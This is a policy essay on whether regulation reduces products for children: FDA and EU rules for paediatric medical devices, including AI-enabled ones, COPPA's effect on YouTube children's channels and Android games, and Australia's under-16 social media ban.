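The 2007 law also requires a yearly count. The FDA's *Premarket Approval of Pediatric Uses of Devices* covers fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024). The agency approved 56 applications that year, 53 by premarket approval and three under the humanitarian exemption. Nineteen (34%) covered paediatric patients. The other 37 were for adults only, all for diseases or conditions that children also have. Between 2008 and 2024, 255 of 869 approvals (29%) were labelled for paediatric use from the start.

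For devices, however, US law counts patients as paediatric until the day before their 22nd birthday. Nine of the 19 paediatric approvals in 2024 were for devices whose youngest intended patients were 18. One is a glucose sensor for people with diabetes aged 18 and over, and another is a blood test for adults with haemophilia B. Without those nine, the paediatric share of approvals falls from 34% to 18%. An earlier paper, *Postmarketing Trials and Pediatric Device Approvals* (Hwang, Kesselheim and Bourgeois, 2014), also found that most high-risk devices for children had been approved on the basis of trials in patients aged 18 or over.

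The same definition inflates the other figure, because it counts a disease as one that children also have if some 20-year-olds have it. The finding that all 37 adult-only devices fall short is therefore less damning than it sounds.

The FDA's tables also list the youngest group for which it approved each device. These are the totals for fiscal 2013 through fiscal 2024.

| Youngest patients on the label | Approvals | Share of all 690 |
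|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 18 | 2.6% |
| Infants under 2 | 20 | 2.9% |
| Children aged 2 to 11 | 52 | 7.5% |
| Adolescents aged 12 to 21 | 117 | 17.0% |
| Adults only | 483 | 70.0% |

Only 13% of approvals covered anyone under 12. In 2023, the best year for paediatric devices, 31 of 59 approvals had a paediatric use, but for 24 of those 31 the youngest patients were adolescents.

The humanitarian exemption accounts for 14 of the 207 paediatric approvals in those years, or about one a year. In 2024, the two paediatric devices approved under it took a median of 437 days from filing to decision, compared with 230 days for the 17 that received ordinary premarket approval. Of the two, one was a treatment for children with kidney failure caused by sepsis, and the other was the haemophilia test for adults. Two devices are too few to prove anything about speed, but they are a reason not to assume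 that requiring less proof makes review faster.

Good children's devices do pass FDA review. In August 2024 the agency approved the Minima stent for newborns, infants and children who weigh at least 1.5 kg and have a narrowed pulmonary artery or aorta. The review took 180 days, and the maker paid no application fee because the device is only for children. The FDA also accepts evidence from adults where it can, and relied on such evidence for seven of the 17 paediatric devices with ordinary approval.

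All these counts leave out devices cleared through a 510(k), which far outnumber those that need premarket approval. They cover the riskiest devices and provide little information about the thermometers, pumps and monitors that make up most of the equipment on a children's ward.

### AI-enabled devices

Most AI medical devices are software that goes through the 510(k) route, so they are a rough test of whether lighter review brings more products for children. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, examined 952 submissions to the FDA between 1995 and 2024. They counted only ages 0 to 17, which avoids the problem with the FDA's own figures. Few devices were labelled for children, and fewer still were only for children. The first device only for children reached the market in 2020, 25 years after the first AI device.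 Radiology, neurology and cardiology had the most paediatric devices, and most other specialties had none that were only for children.

The shortage could matter more as the market grows. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 authorisations by the end of 2025, 331 of them in that year. A program trained on adult scans may misread a child's, because organs and bones change with age. Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, note that the FDA expects makers to validate AI devices clinically but does not require them to say whether they did so in children. A hospital may therefore have no easy way to tell whether a program without a children's label would work on a child.

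AI medical devices don't need a smaller version or a new production line for children, and most don't go through the strictest review. Their makers still need children's scans and records to train and test them, and these are scarcer than adults' data. It is hard to blame heavy premarket review for how few of these devices are labeled for children.

### Why Europe tightened its rules

EU rules on medical devices began as a way to help trade. Two laws, from 1990 and 1993, replaced national standards with shared requirements. A maker of a riskier device hired a notified body, an independent commercial organisation authorised by a national regulator, to check the product. Once the product passed, the maker could put a CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU.

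*Orphan Medical Devices and Pediatric Cardiology* (Melvin, Kenny and colleagues, 2022) explains that under the old system, a maker could sell a high-risk device without a clinical study by relying on laboratory tests or claiming that the device was equivalent to another. This led to some notorious failures, including a faulty hip implant and surgical mesh. Devices first approved in Europe also had more safety alerts and recalls than those first approved in the United States.

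The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced the old laws on 26 May 2021. It keeps notified bodies and CE marks, and sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III according to their intended purpose and risks. It requires more clinical evidence, especially for high-risk devices, and stricter supervision of notified bodies. The new rules also apply to devices already on sale, whereas the United States let existing products stay on the market when it first regulated devices in 1976.

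Every notified body had to requalify, and there were soon too few of them. The old system had 96 at one point, but only 31 had qualified under the new one by July 2022. They had issued 1,069 new certificates, out of at least 24,073 that needed renewal. A maker could not ask a notified body for advice before applying, although the FDA answers such questions. If problems remained after about three rounds of corrections, the notified body rejected the application.

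Neither the old device rules nor the MDR had a special route for rare diseases or children. The EU had created one for rare-disease medicines in 2000 and for children's medicines in 2006. The Commission consulted on doing the same for devices in 2007, but the EU created no such route. A children's catheter therefore faced the same demands as an adult one of the same class, so the MDR isn't strictly an example of asymmetric scrutiny. Its burden was heavier for children's devices only relative to their much smaller sales.

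### A heart catheter for newborns

Some babies are born with the two main arteries of the heart swapped, so blood from the lungs goes straight back to the lungs and too little oxygen reaches the rest of the body. In 1966 the American cardiologist William Rashkind described a way to keep them alive until surgery. The doctor passes a thin tube with a balloon at its tip into the heart and uses the balloon to enlarge the opening between the two upper chambers, so that the blood can mix and the baby gets more oxygen. The condition affects fewer than one baby in 3,000.

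Three companies sold suitable catheters in Europe in about 2019: Edwards Lifesciences, Medtronic and NuMed. Edwards and Medtronic then had to recall theirs because of technical faults, leaving NuMed's as the only one Melvin and colleagues knew to be available. NuMed gave them the following figures for the cost and time of regulatory assessment.

| | European Union | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
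| Fee | €135,844 every five years | €3,030 once | €7,412 once, then €283 a year |
| Time | 18 to 24 months | 30 days | 47 days |

These figures come from a company that would benefit from cheaper assessment, and they aren't fully comparable. The American time is for a special 510(k), a fast route for changes to a device that the maker can already sell, and the Canadian figures are for an amendment to an existing licence. A first American clearance would normally take months, though the fee would be the same. The American fee also covers only part of the cost of review because taxpayers fund much of the FDA's work, while a notified body depends on its fees. Even so, these differences are unlikely to explain a more than fortyfold gap in fees.

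A fee of €135,844 also looks smaller when spread over five years of sales. If NuMed sold 500 of the catheters a year in the EU, an invented figure, the fee would come to about €54 per catheter. At 100 a year, it would be about €270. Hospitals could probably pay that for a product that keeps a newborn alive, provided the company could raise its price. But the fee excludes staff time spent on documents and the cost of gathering clinical data, which the maker must continue for as long as it sells the device. A small company may also find the wait harder to survive than the fee. NuMed's existing certificate was due to expire, and Melvin and colleagues warned that the catheter might be off the European market for at least a year from July 2023.

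The warning came before March 2023, when the EU extended the transition for devices with old certificates, subject to conditions, until the end of 2027 or 2028 depending on their risk class. The extension postponed the problem for many products that could not get a new certificate in time.

### What doctors did when devices disappeared

Doctors could do Rashkind's procedure at the bedside, guided by ultrasound. NuMed's catheter, which was still available after the recalls, has to go in over a wire, and some doctors who weren't used to this preferred to move the baby to a catheter laboratory. If that catheter also disappeared, the alternatives would be a different kind of balloon, an emergency operation to switch the arteries, or a heart-lung machine followed by surgery. Melvin and colleagues expected these to be more costly and possibly less effective, with more complications. They had no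 data on how babies had fared since the recalls.

Withdrawing an adult device can cause the same difficulty. Cook Medical's Formula 414 was a stent for the arteries of the kidney. Because it was small enough, doctors also used it off-label in newborns with a narrowed aorta, and in infants to widen the outlet from the right side of the heart. Cook stopped selling it in Europe in about 2021. The other sizes it still sold needed thicker guide wires and were less suitable for newborns, so the remaining options included stretching the vessel with a balloon or operating.

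For Cook, this was a change to its range of kidney stents. A company that reviews its range by sales could drop a product without knowing that doctors depend on it for children. In this case, the loss of the general tool also ended the off-label use that had filled the gap. The users then moved to surgery or to a device that fitted less well.

Melvin and colleagues advised cardiologists to ask manufacturers early about planned withdrawals, practise with alternatives and, in some cases, build up stocks. A national regulator can allow the sale of a device without a CE mark, but the hospital or maker may need to apply separately for each country or even each patient. The European Commission can extend such a permit to the whole EU, but by 2022 it had never done so.

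### How much did Europe lose?

In an April 2022 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, more than half of manufacturers expected to cut their range, and those manufacturers intended to drop a third of their devices. In another industry survey from that year, 89% of respondents preferred to launch innovative devices in the United States before the EU. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026) cites later surveys in which half of clinicians reported trouble getting devices since the MDR, and half of hospital pharmacists said that shortages made it harder to give patients the best care. It adds that many of the discontinued products served patients with rare conditions who had no alternative.

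MedTech Europe represents the companies that want lighter rules, and its 2022 survey recorded their plans before the EU gave them more time. The surveys of clinicians and pharmacists show that shortages are common, but recalls, supply problems and ordinary business decisions also cause them. None of these figures is specific to children's devices.

A count of withdrawals would be much better evidence, but in 2022 Europe had no central record of how many devices existed for children or rare diseases, let alone how many had been withdrawn. The 2021 rule change ought to be a good natural experiment, with the United States as the comparison, but nobody has the European numbers from before and after. A rule backed by the European Parliament in April 2024 may help future researchers. It would require manufacturers to give regulators six months' notice of expected supply problems, according to RAPS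 (2024), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals.

Some people suspect companies of using the regulation as an excuse to drop products they no longer wanted to make. This is hard to prove or disprove, because low sales and an expensive renewal are both reasons to stop making a product. The catheter recalls had a clear technical cause, and Melvin and colleagues do not show that the MDR led Cook to withdraw its stent.

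The strongest support for the companies' account comes from the EU itself. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) draws on an evaluation that found real gains in safety, performance and openness, but often at disproportionate cost. In the proposal, as quoted by the industry news site MedTech Dive, the Commission accepts that the cost of moving to the new rules led to the loss of some devices for small groups of patients. The European Parliament (2024) had already noted that financial and administrative difficulties persisted, particularly for paediatric and rare-disease devices. The Commission wrote the original rules and has little to gain from exaggerating their faults, although it was also under political pressure to reduce bureaucracy. The MDR has therefore very probably caused the loss of some children's devices, but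 the number is unknown.

### The reform of 2025 and 2026

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed amending the regulation. It expects savings of €3.3 billion a year, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025), with much of that coming from general changes. Certificates would no longer expire every five years. Instead, notified bodies would check devices periodically, with the level of scrutiny depending on risk. NuMed's largest cost recurs every five years, so this change could help the small catheter maker more than any special scheme would, depending on what the periodic checks cost.

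The proposal also has specific measures for orphan devices, meaning those for rare conditions:

- Notified bodies would put them ahead of other products and could review evidence in stages as it arrives.
- The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that a device could get a certificate on limited clinical data if the benefit of having it at once outweighs the risk of waiting for more. A certificate would also be possible if the balance of benefit and risk is favourable and the maker promises to collect more data after sale.
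- Some older orphan devices could stay on sale without a new assessment, much as old American devices did after 1976.

Like the humanitarian exemption, the second measure accepts weaker evidence for devices that few people need. As safeguards, a notified body could limit how long the certificate lasts and require particular follow-up studies. Another law firm, Bristows, notes that existing EU guidance on orphan devices also suggests telling users about the device's status on the label.

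However, a child-sized version of a device for a common illness would not qualify as an orphan device, although its market might be just as small. MedTech Europe wants the new article on these routes to name paediatric devices explicitly. The request is self-interested, but the article does omit them. The proposal would help babies with rare heart defects far more than children with common conditions who need a smaller version of an adult device.

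The International Diabetes Federation, which represents people who depend on devices every day, has urged that patient safety remain central to the reform. The concern comes from Europe's old rules, which let faulty implants through. The EU could return to that system if notified bodies accept thin evidence for many devices. Limiting the exception to rare conditions with few alternatives reduces that risk, since these patients have more to lose from having no device.

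The Parliament's public health committee approved a version that keeps most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The member states agreed their own position on 8 December. In its statement *Medizinprodukte*, the TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, welcomed progress but warned that fewer independent checks and weaker requirements for AI would leave gaps in safety. The association, some of whose members earn money from those checks, would prefer lighter and cheaper reviews for manufacturers with a good record. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a single text before any of this becomes law.

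### Why lighter American rules did not close the gap

The United States already has much of what the EU is considering. Children's devices can qualify for a lower standard of proof, and applications for devices made only for children are free. The FDA offers advice before a company applies and gives grants to groups that help inventors of paediatric devices. Yet only 13% of approvals of high-risk devices in the last 12 years covered children under 12, and the humanitarian exemption produced about one paediatric approval a year.

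Review is only one of the costs of making a device. A company must also design it, test it, set up production for a small number of units and persuade hospitals to buy it. In a 2018 FDA survey cited by Melvin and colleagues, clinicians ranked development costs and lack of profit as the biggest obstacles to new devices for children and rare diseases. The clinicians were giving their opinion of companies' decisions, not reporting from company accounts, but their answer fits the figures. Permission to profit from a humanitarian device is worth little to a company that can sell it to only a few hundred patients.

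Off-label use weakens the incentive further, as it did with medicines. A company that already sells adult stents to children's hospitals would gain few extra sales by paying for a trial in infants. Device makers have had neither the reward nor the general duty that got drug companies to study children, which is probably the main reason the lighter American rules achieved so little.

The rules may matter more for existing devices than for new ones. NuMed could update its catheter in the United States for a few thousand euros, while a European renewal put the future of the same product in doubt. Once a device is in production, its maker may stop selling it if keeping it on the market costs too much. A lighter review can keep such a device on sale, but it is much less likely to persuade a company to develop a new one.

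## The US children's privacy law, YouTube and children's apps

Websites, videos and games don't need approval in the United States before children can use them. The main federal protection for children online is a privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which restricts the data companies can collect from children under 13 without a parent's permission. The burden on children's products is therefore the cost of asking parents, or the advertising income a company gives up if it doesn't ask. This burden is easier to study than the cost of reviewing drugs or devices, because websites publish what their users upload and watch. Researchers were able to count children's videos before and after the government began enforcing COPPA against YouTube.

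### When the Act applies

Congress left the detailed rules to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The current version, the eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, requires a company to tell parents what data it collects and to get their "verifiable" consent before collecting it. The company must also let parents review the data and refuse further use of it. It can get consent through a signed form, a card payment, a call with trained staff or a check of the parent's identity document.

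Under the U.S. Code's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998* (2022), a company has these duties if its service is directed to children or if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child.

The FTC judges for itself whether a service is directed to children, looking at the subject matter, the use of cartoon characters, the music, the advertising and any good evidence of who the users are. The owner of a nursery-rhyme site can't avoid the Act by calling it a site for adults. If a service appeals to children but they aren't its main audience, the owner may ask visitors their age, in a neutral way that doesn't encourage them to lie, and apply the protections only to those under 13.

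A service for the general public has much lighter obligations. An article in National Law Review explains the FTC's view that the Act does not cover such a service just because some children visit it. The Act applies only if the company actually knows that a user is a child. A company that never learns its users' ages therefore has no duties to their parents under the Act, while one that investigates and finds children must get parental consent or stop collecting their data.

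The law became more expensive for free services in 2013, when the FTC added persistent identifiers to its definition of personal information. These are codes, such as a number stored in a cookie, that let a company recognise the same user over time and across websites. Personalised advertising depends on them. In *COPPAcalypse?*, an economic study of YouTube, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that getting consent is rarely worth the cost for a free service, so the Act in effect bans personalised adverts on free services. Paid services can get consent more easily, because a parent's card payment can also serve as consent.

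### Banning under-13s instead of asking their parents

Many general services complied by banning everyone under 13 in their terms of service, which the Act doesn't require. A ban spares a company the cost of obtaining consent and much of the risk of a fine. If a child gives a false birth date, the company still lacks the actual knowledge that would trigger its duties. In 2011 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company kept younger children out only because of the Act. Like the disclaimer on a drug label, the ban excludes children on paper from a product that many of them use.

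boyd, Hargittai and colleagues (2011), in *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age*, surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14 in July 2011. According to the parents, 19% of the 10-year-olds had a Facebook account, as did 32% of the 11-year-olds and 55% of the 12-year-olds. Most parents had known when the child signed up. Of those who knew that their child had joined before turning 13, 68% had helped to create the account.

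Among parents who had helped an underage child join Facebook, 90% knew it had a minimum age, though some parents thought the limit was only a recommendation. More than three quarters of all parents would let a child join a service below its age limit in some situations, most often for school or to keep in touch with family. Half would allow it only under supervision. When the researchers asked why sites had a minimum age, the most common answer was "I don't know", and others mentioned adult content or sexual predators. Only two parents mentioned privacy. The law was meant to inform parents about data collection, but parents understood the resulting age limit as a sort of maturity rating.

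The sample came from an online panel of volunteers, and parents can be wrong about what their children do. But when the Pew Research Center surveyed young people themselves at about the same time, 45% of the 12-year-olds who went online reported using a social network, which is close to the parents' answers.

The survey shows clearly that children under 13 used a general service without the protections the Act was supposed to give them. It is weaker evidence that the Act drove them there. Children wanted to be on Facebook because their friends were, and a separate children's version might have attracted few of them. YouTube Kids, a separate app that YouTube launched in 2015 with selected videos and no personalised adverts, offers a rough test of whether children would use such a version. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 76% of American children aged 8 to 12 watched YouTube,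 but only 23% had ever used YouTube Kids and 7% used it more than any other video service. The app was more popular with younger children, and 39% of British children aged 5 to 7 used it exclusively. By the age of about eight, though, most children preferred YouTube, even though YouTube Kids was free.

The bans also had some effect. boyd and colleagues cite European research which found that under-13s were generally more likely to use social networks in countries where the leading site had no age limit. Some children's services, such as Club Penguin and Neopets, stayed in business by limiting features or getting parents' consent, often through a credit card. The companies that banned children were mostly general ones, which could do without them as official users and in practice kept many of them.

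boyd and colleagues recommended that lawmakers avoid privacy rules based on age, because companies would respond in the same way. A different response is to make platforms check. That is the idea behind newer laws on minimum ages for social media, which leave a company less room to benefit from not knowing.

### The case against YouTube

YouTube had the usual age limit, requiring people to be 13 to open a Google account, but it also had many videos of nursery rhymes and toy reviews. In 2018 the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (now Fairplay), the Center for Digital Democracy and other advocacy groups complained to the FTC that Google, YouTube's owner, was collecting data from children to sell advertising.

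Google's sales material supported the complaint. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, quotes a presentation in which Google told toy brands that YouTube was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11". Meanwhile, the company was telling content providers that the site had no users under 13. This evidence was important because the actual-knowledge trigger would have required the FTC to prove in court that Google knew which channels were for children.

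On 4 September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million, the largest penalty under the Act at the time, to settle the case. The settlement also required YouTube to set up a system for channel owners to identify children's videos. From January 2020, owners had to mark a whole channel or individual videos as "made for kids". YouTube added software that detects signs such as child actors, toys and songs, and can override the owner's label. The FTC warned that a creator who failed to label a children's video could face a penalty of up to $42,530 per video.

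YouTube stopped showing personalised adverts on videos with the label and stopped using personal data to recommend them. It also removed comments, notifications of new videos and the option to save a video to a playlist. The changes applied worldwide to all viewers, including adults.

YouTube's changes may have been stricter than the law. The FTC's rule allows a company to use persistent identifiers to personalise content, as long as it doesn't build a profile of the person or use the data to contact them. Collins also notes in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy* that some of YouTube's obligations went beyond the Act. Any loss of children's videos after January 2020 therefore resulted from the law, the settlement and YouTube's own caution, and no study can fully separate these causes.

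### How the researchers measured the effect

In 2019, enforcement of the law changed on a known date for only some YouTube channels, while the text of the law stayed the same. Johnson and colleagues used this to compare children's channels with others. They studied 1.8 million videos from 5,066 leading American channels in education, entertainment, and film and animation between July 2018 and December 2020. Before the announcement, 697 of the channels had released only children's videos, 3,772 had released none, and 597 had released a mix.

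To illustrate their method, difference-in-differences, with invented numbers, suppose children's channels released ten videos a week before the change and nine after it. A simple comparison gives a fall of 10%. But if other channels went from ten to eleven over the same period, the children's channels would probably have reached eleven too without the change. The estimated effect is the gap between nine and eleven, a fall of 18%. The method subtracts anything that affected both groups equally, such as the time of year. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same path without the change.

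Researchers can't check that assumption directly, but they can see whether the groups moved together beforehand. Pure children's channels did, but mixed channels were already declining relative to the others, so the estimate of their output is less reliable. The researchers also compared each type of channel with its own record a year earlier. The result for children's channels was almost identical, but the coefficient for mixed channels' output fell from 0.136 to 0.052.

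### What happened to children's videos

The version of *COPPAcalypse?* published in *Management Science* reports that children's channels released 18% fewer videos and lost 20% of their views compared with the control group. The full 2024 working paper breaks the results down by channel size.

| Change after January 2020 | All children's channels | Smallest quarter | Largest quarter | Mixed channels |
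|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos released | −18% | −24% | −11% | −16% |
| Views | −20% | −36% | +2% (not significant) | −13% |
| New subscribers | −25% | −46% | +2% (not significant) | −24% |

Johnson and colleagues' conference slides give a lower figure for output, 13% fewer videos, and higher figures for the audience, 22% fewer views and 29% fewer new subscribers. The results are the same, but the slides present coefficients from a logarithmic model as percentages. The coefficient of −0.222 for views means a fall of 1 − e^(−0.222), or about 20%. Video counts are often zero in a given week, so the researchers added one to each count before taking the logarithm. If a channel goes from 2 videos a week to 1.64, its output falls by 18%, but the logarithm of its count plus one falls by only about 0.13.

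In 2020, 17.5% of the children's channels released nothing, compared with 5.1% of the channels that had no children's videos. At the lower rate, about 86 fewer children's channels would have stopped. Other channels changed their subject. That year, 36% of the mixed channels made no children's videos, while only 2.3% of the pure children's channels switched completely. A channel that already has an older audience can move towards it, but a nursery-rhyme channel has no obvious alternative.

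The quality of the videos also seems to have fallen. The share of original content on children's channels dropped by 9%, as creators reused more old material, for example in song compilations. The share of videos with captions written by a person dropped by 28%. Accurate captions help deaf children and those learning to read, and YouTube's automatic ones made many mistakes. Viewers' ratings fell by 9%, though this may partly reflect worse recommendations. Educational channels cut their output about as much as other children's channels.

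Creators probably made these cuts because their advertising income fell. YouTube doesn't publish advert prices, but one children's creator gave the researchers data showing a fall of 73%. Some channels that had switched off personalised adverts as a test reported losses of 60–90%. If such losses were typical, an 18% cut in output is surprisingly small. Some creators were also earning money from sponsors, merchandise or YouTube Kids, which had never carried personalised adverts. Reusing old videos also let them keep to a schedule more cheaply, so new original material fell by closer to a quarter.

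The study has several weaknesses, some of which could make it understate the losses and others overstate them. The sample came from a list of top channels made in June 2021, so it would miss any channel that had collapsed by then, and the true losses may be larger. It also leaves out channels that never started, which is the kind of exit that matters most in the argument about missing products. But advertisers may have moved money to the comparison channels and helped them grow, which would exaggerate the effect. The pandemic also began two months into the new policy, and views of children's videos rose briefly when schools closed.

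The table gives the effect on a typical channel. The largest channels, such as Cocomelon and Ryan's World, have most of the audience and lost no measurable share of it, so total viewing fell less than the percentages suggest, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. Most small children probably kept watching the same songs. The children who lost out were those who liked a little-known channel that YouTube could no longer steer them to.

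### Where the viewers went

The researchers counted views but couldn't track individual viewers, so they don't know what children did instead. They conclude that viewers did not find enough substitutes among children's videos on YouTube. Some children may have gone outside or watched television, while others may have moved to YouTube videos without the label, which still had personalised adverts and recommendations. Because the restrictions apply to videos rather than to children, a ten-year-old who switched from a children's science channel to a general gaming channel would have lost the protection. Such switching would also have raised the comparison group's views, making the measured fall look larger than it was.

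The best evidence on substitutes comes from adults. In one experiment that Johnson and colleagues cite, people who lost access to YouTube turned to other social media more than to other entertainment apps. In another, people who had to cut down on a group of apps, including YouTube, moved about half of that time to other apps on their phones. These results are a weak guide to how young children behave, because young children have less choice over what they do and their parents may step in.

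### Targeted adverts in Android games

Google made a similar change to its app store in 2019, when it banned targeted advertising in Android games for children. Kircher and Foerderer (2024) studied how developers responded. The ban covered only children's games, according to their university (TUM, 2023), so there was again a natural comparison group. The news site IO+ reports that they compared the year before the ban with the ten months after it.

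Johnson and colleagues summarise the result as lower investment by developers in their children's apps. They also cite related work by Kircher, Foerderer and Kai-Lung Hui, in which developers raised their prices. Charging replaces the lost advertising income and can make it easier to obtain a parent's consent under the Act. But it also shifts the cost of a game from advertisers to families, and those who can't or won't pay may look for another free game. An article about the study in Platform Papers concludes that a general ban on targeted adverts would hit start-ups particularly hard, much as small channels lost most on YouTube.

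According to TUM, Kircher advised companies to find out early which functions users would pay for. That may work for a popular game with keen parents, but it's less promising for a small educational app whose users come from poorer homes.

Kircher and Foerderer also studied the YouTube settlement, using 1,676 educational channels from several English-speaking countries. Johnson and colleagues report that uploads fell by 9.6% in that study, and they also found a decline in their own. Unlike Johnson and colleagues, Kircher and Foerderer found that subscribers rose, overall and among the less popular channels. This may be because they left out channels that had closed, while Johnson and colleagues kept them in.

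### Were the lost videos worth keeping?

The groups that complained to the FTC dispute that children lost much. Fairplay's *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* argues that children's videos were lucrative only because YouTube placed illegal adverts on them. On this view, the earlier number of videos is the wrong baseline because it resulted from lawbreaking. Fairplay also says children don't benefit from an endless supply and need a limited amount of good material from people who understand child development, preferably publicly funded and without adverts.

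Fairplay sympathised with the creators and blamed Google for their losses. It asked the company to spend a promised $100 million fund on advert-free children's videos, and to take less than its usual 45% share of advertising revenue from people who make good children's videos. The Center for Digital Democracy complained that Google had designed its response so that independent creators would bear the burden.

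The point about illegal income is strong. A factory that saves money by dumping waste will make more goods than one that obeys the law, but anyone who counts the difference as a cost of environmental rules should also count the cleaner river. Johnson and colleagues measured the equivalent of the goods but did not put a price on children's privacy. They said that children's privacy is probably highly valuable in general, but that the value of this particular protection, which stops companies from tracking a device that a child uses, is uncertain. Their estimates can't show whether children were better or worse off overall.

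They also doubt whether the usual economic reasoning, that people who watch less of something free have lost something they valued, applies to children's viewing. It doesn't apply if YouTube is addictive or bad for children, but there is little research on this. Even if YouTube is harmful, whether children gain from watching less of it depends on what they do instead, which could be worse.

The evidence supports Fairplay's argument about quality less well. Fairplay could be right that children don't need more videos, but creators also cut original material and human captions, and educational channels were affected too. The fall was steepest among small channels, while the giant channels most like the old commercial cartoons kept their audience. Lower advertising income did not select for good videos. Public funding could do that, but the settlement didn't include any.

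The YouTube and Android cases are also poor evidence about stricter review, because nobody reviewed whether the videos or games were good for children. Creators lost a source of income, and any rule that took away the same income, such as a tax on adverts, could have had the same effect. The studies are good evidence for the narrower claim that if companies earn much less from serving a particular group, they will make less for it and put less effort into what they do make.

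### Disney and the wrong label

Relabelling is easy on YouTube because channel owners choose the initial label. Johnson and colleagues point out that a creator could switch from videos for 12-year-olds to videos for 13-year-olds with little change, or use discretion in borderline cases. They warn that the loss of children's material on mixed channels may therefore look larger than it was. Simple relabelling can't explain most of the results for pure children's channels, because few of them became mixed and many stopped entirely.

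Suppose, for illustration, that a video earns its owner $5 per thousand views with personalised adverts and $1.50 without them. At 100,000 views, a false label brings in an extra $350, so a creator who saw more than about a 0.8% chance of the full $42,530 penalty would expect to lose money by cheating. At 50 million views, it brings in an extra $175,000, about four times the maximum penalty for that video. The threat of a fine is therefore strongest for small creators, who were also the ones losing most of their audience.

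In the best-known case, Disney agreed to a $10 million settlement with the FTC over children's videos on YouTube that lacked the right label. Without the label, YouTube treats a cartoon like any other video and can show personalised adverts to the children watching it. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that parents, not companies like Disney, should decide how their children's information is used, My Privacy Blog reports.

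A settlement doesn't establish whether the wrong labels were deliberate. Disney is one of Johnson and colleagues' examples of a mixed owner, with Mickey Mouse cartoons for small children as well as Marvel and *Star Wars* videos for older viewers. Such an owner can mislabel many videos by choosing one label for a whole channel. The effect on a child's data is the same whether or not the mislabeling is deliberate. Disney had a simpler way than drug and device makers to keep serving children while avoiding the burden, and the FTC had to find out about the mislabeling afterwards.

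### The rule in 2026

The FTC amended its rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Under the main change, parents can let a service collect their child's data without also letting it share the data with other companies, unless the service can't work without sharing it. The FTC says this means parents must opt in to targeted advertising by third parties. Companies may keep children's data only as long as they reasonably need it for a specific purpose. Biometric data, such as voiceprints, and government identity numbers now count as personal information. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Finnegan.

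Requiring separate consent could further reduce advertising income for services that had obtained one broad permission from parents. The requirement makes little difference to YouTube's children's videos, which lost personalised adverts in 2020. The FTC also dropped some stricter proposals, including limits on using push notifications to draw children back to an app without a parent's consent.

The two triggers remain, and so does the advantage of not knowing a user's age. Age checks used to add to the problem, since a company might have to collect personal data from a child to discover that the user was a child. In February 2026 the FTC announced that it would not enforce the consent requirement against companies that collect data only to verify age. The law firm Davis Polk explains that these companies must still comply with the rest of the rule. The change removes a legal risk from checking,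 but a company that learns a user is 11 still has to get a parent's consent or turn the child away, so a general service that can choose whether to check still has a reason not to.

Congress is considering a wider law, the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA 2.0. The Senate passed its version unanimously on 5 March 2026, and in June the House included a different version in a larger package, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *COPPA 2.0 redline Senate vs. House* (2026). The House passed the package by 267 votes to 117. Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026) reports that the package left out a general obligation on platforms to protect young users, known as a duty of care, which senators consider essential. In August a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own, and several senators called the House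 package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

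## Minimum ages for social media

American privacy law gives companies a reason not to find out how old their users are. Australia has tried to remove that reason by requiring large social media platforms, since 10 December 2025, to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Because the law shuts a known group out of popular services from a known date, it is a useful test of displacement, the step in the claim that is usually guesswork.

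The Australian case can show only where young people go when a service closes to them, because parliament ordered the exclusion, whereas the claim is about developers who choose to leave. The social network Bluesky's withdrawal from Mississippi and the closure of some small British forums are better evidence that rules make services close.

### What Australia's law covers

In November 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, judged that ten platforms met the law's definition: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. According to eSafety's first compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the regulator has no power to declare a service covered. Each company must decide for itself whether the law applies, and several companies not on the list, including Bluesky, told eSafety that they thought it applied to them.

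The law has wide gaps. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) notes that it leaves out online games and messaging services such as WhatsApp. The law also restricts only accounts, so a 14-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in. Parents can't let their child keep an account, but neither parent nor child is penalized if the child has one.

Platforms must find and remove underage users' existing accounts, block new ones and deal with attempts to get round the checks. They can choose the method, but eSafety says asking users their age is not enough. A company that fails to take reasonable steps can be fined up to A$49.5 million, about US$34.5 million, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

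Platforms told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and had blocked more than 300,000 others by early March. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, puts its own total for the first year at 1,536,000, as reported in The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Because one child may have had several accounts, some of them long abandoned, these totals are a better measure of what platforms did than of how many children left.

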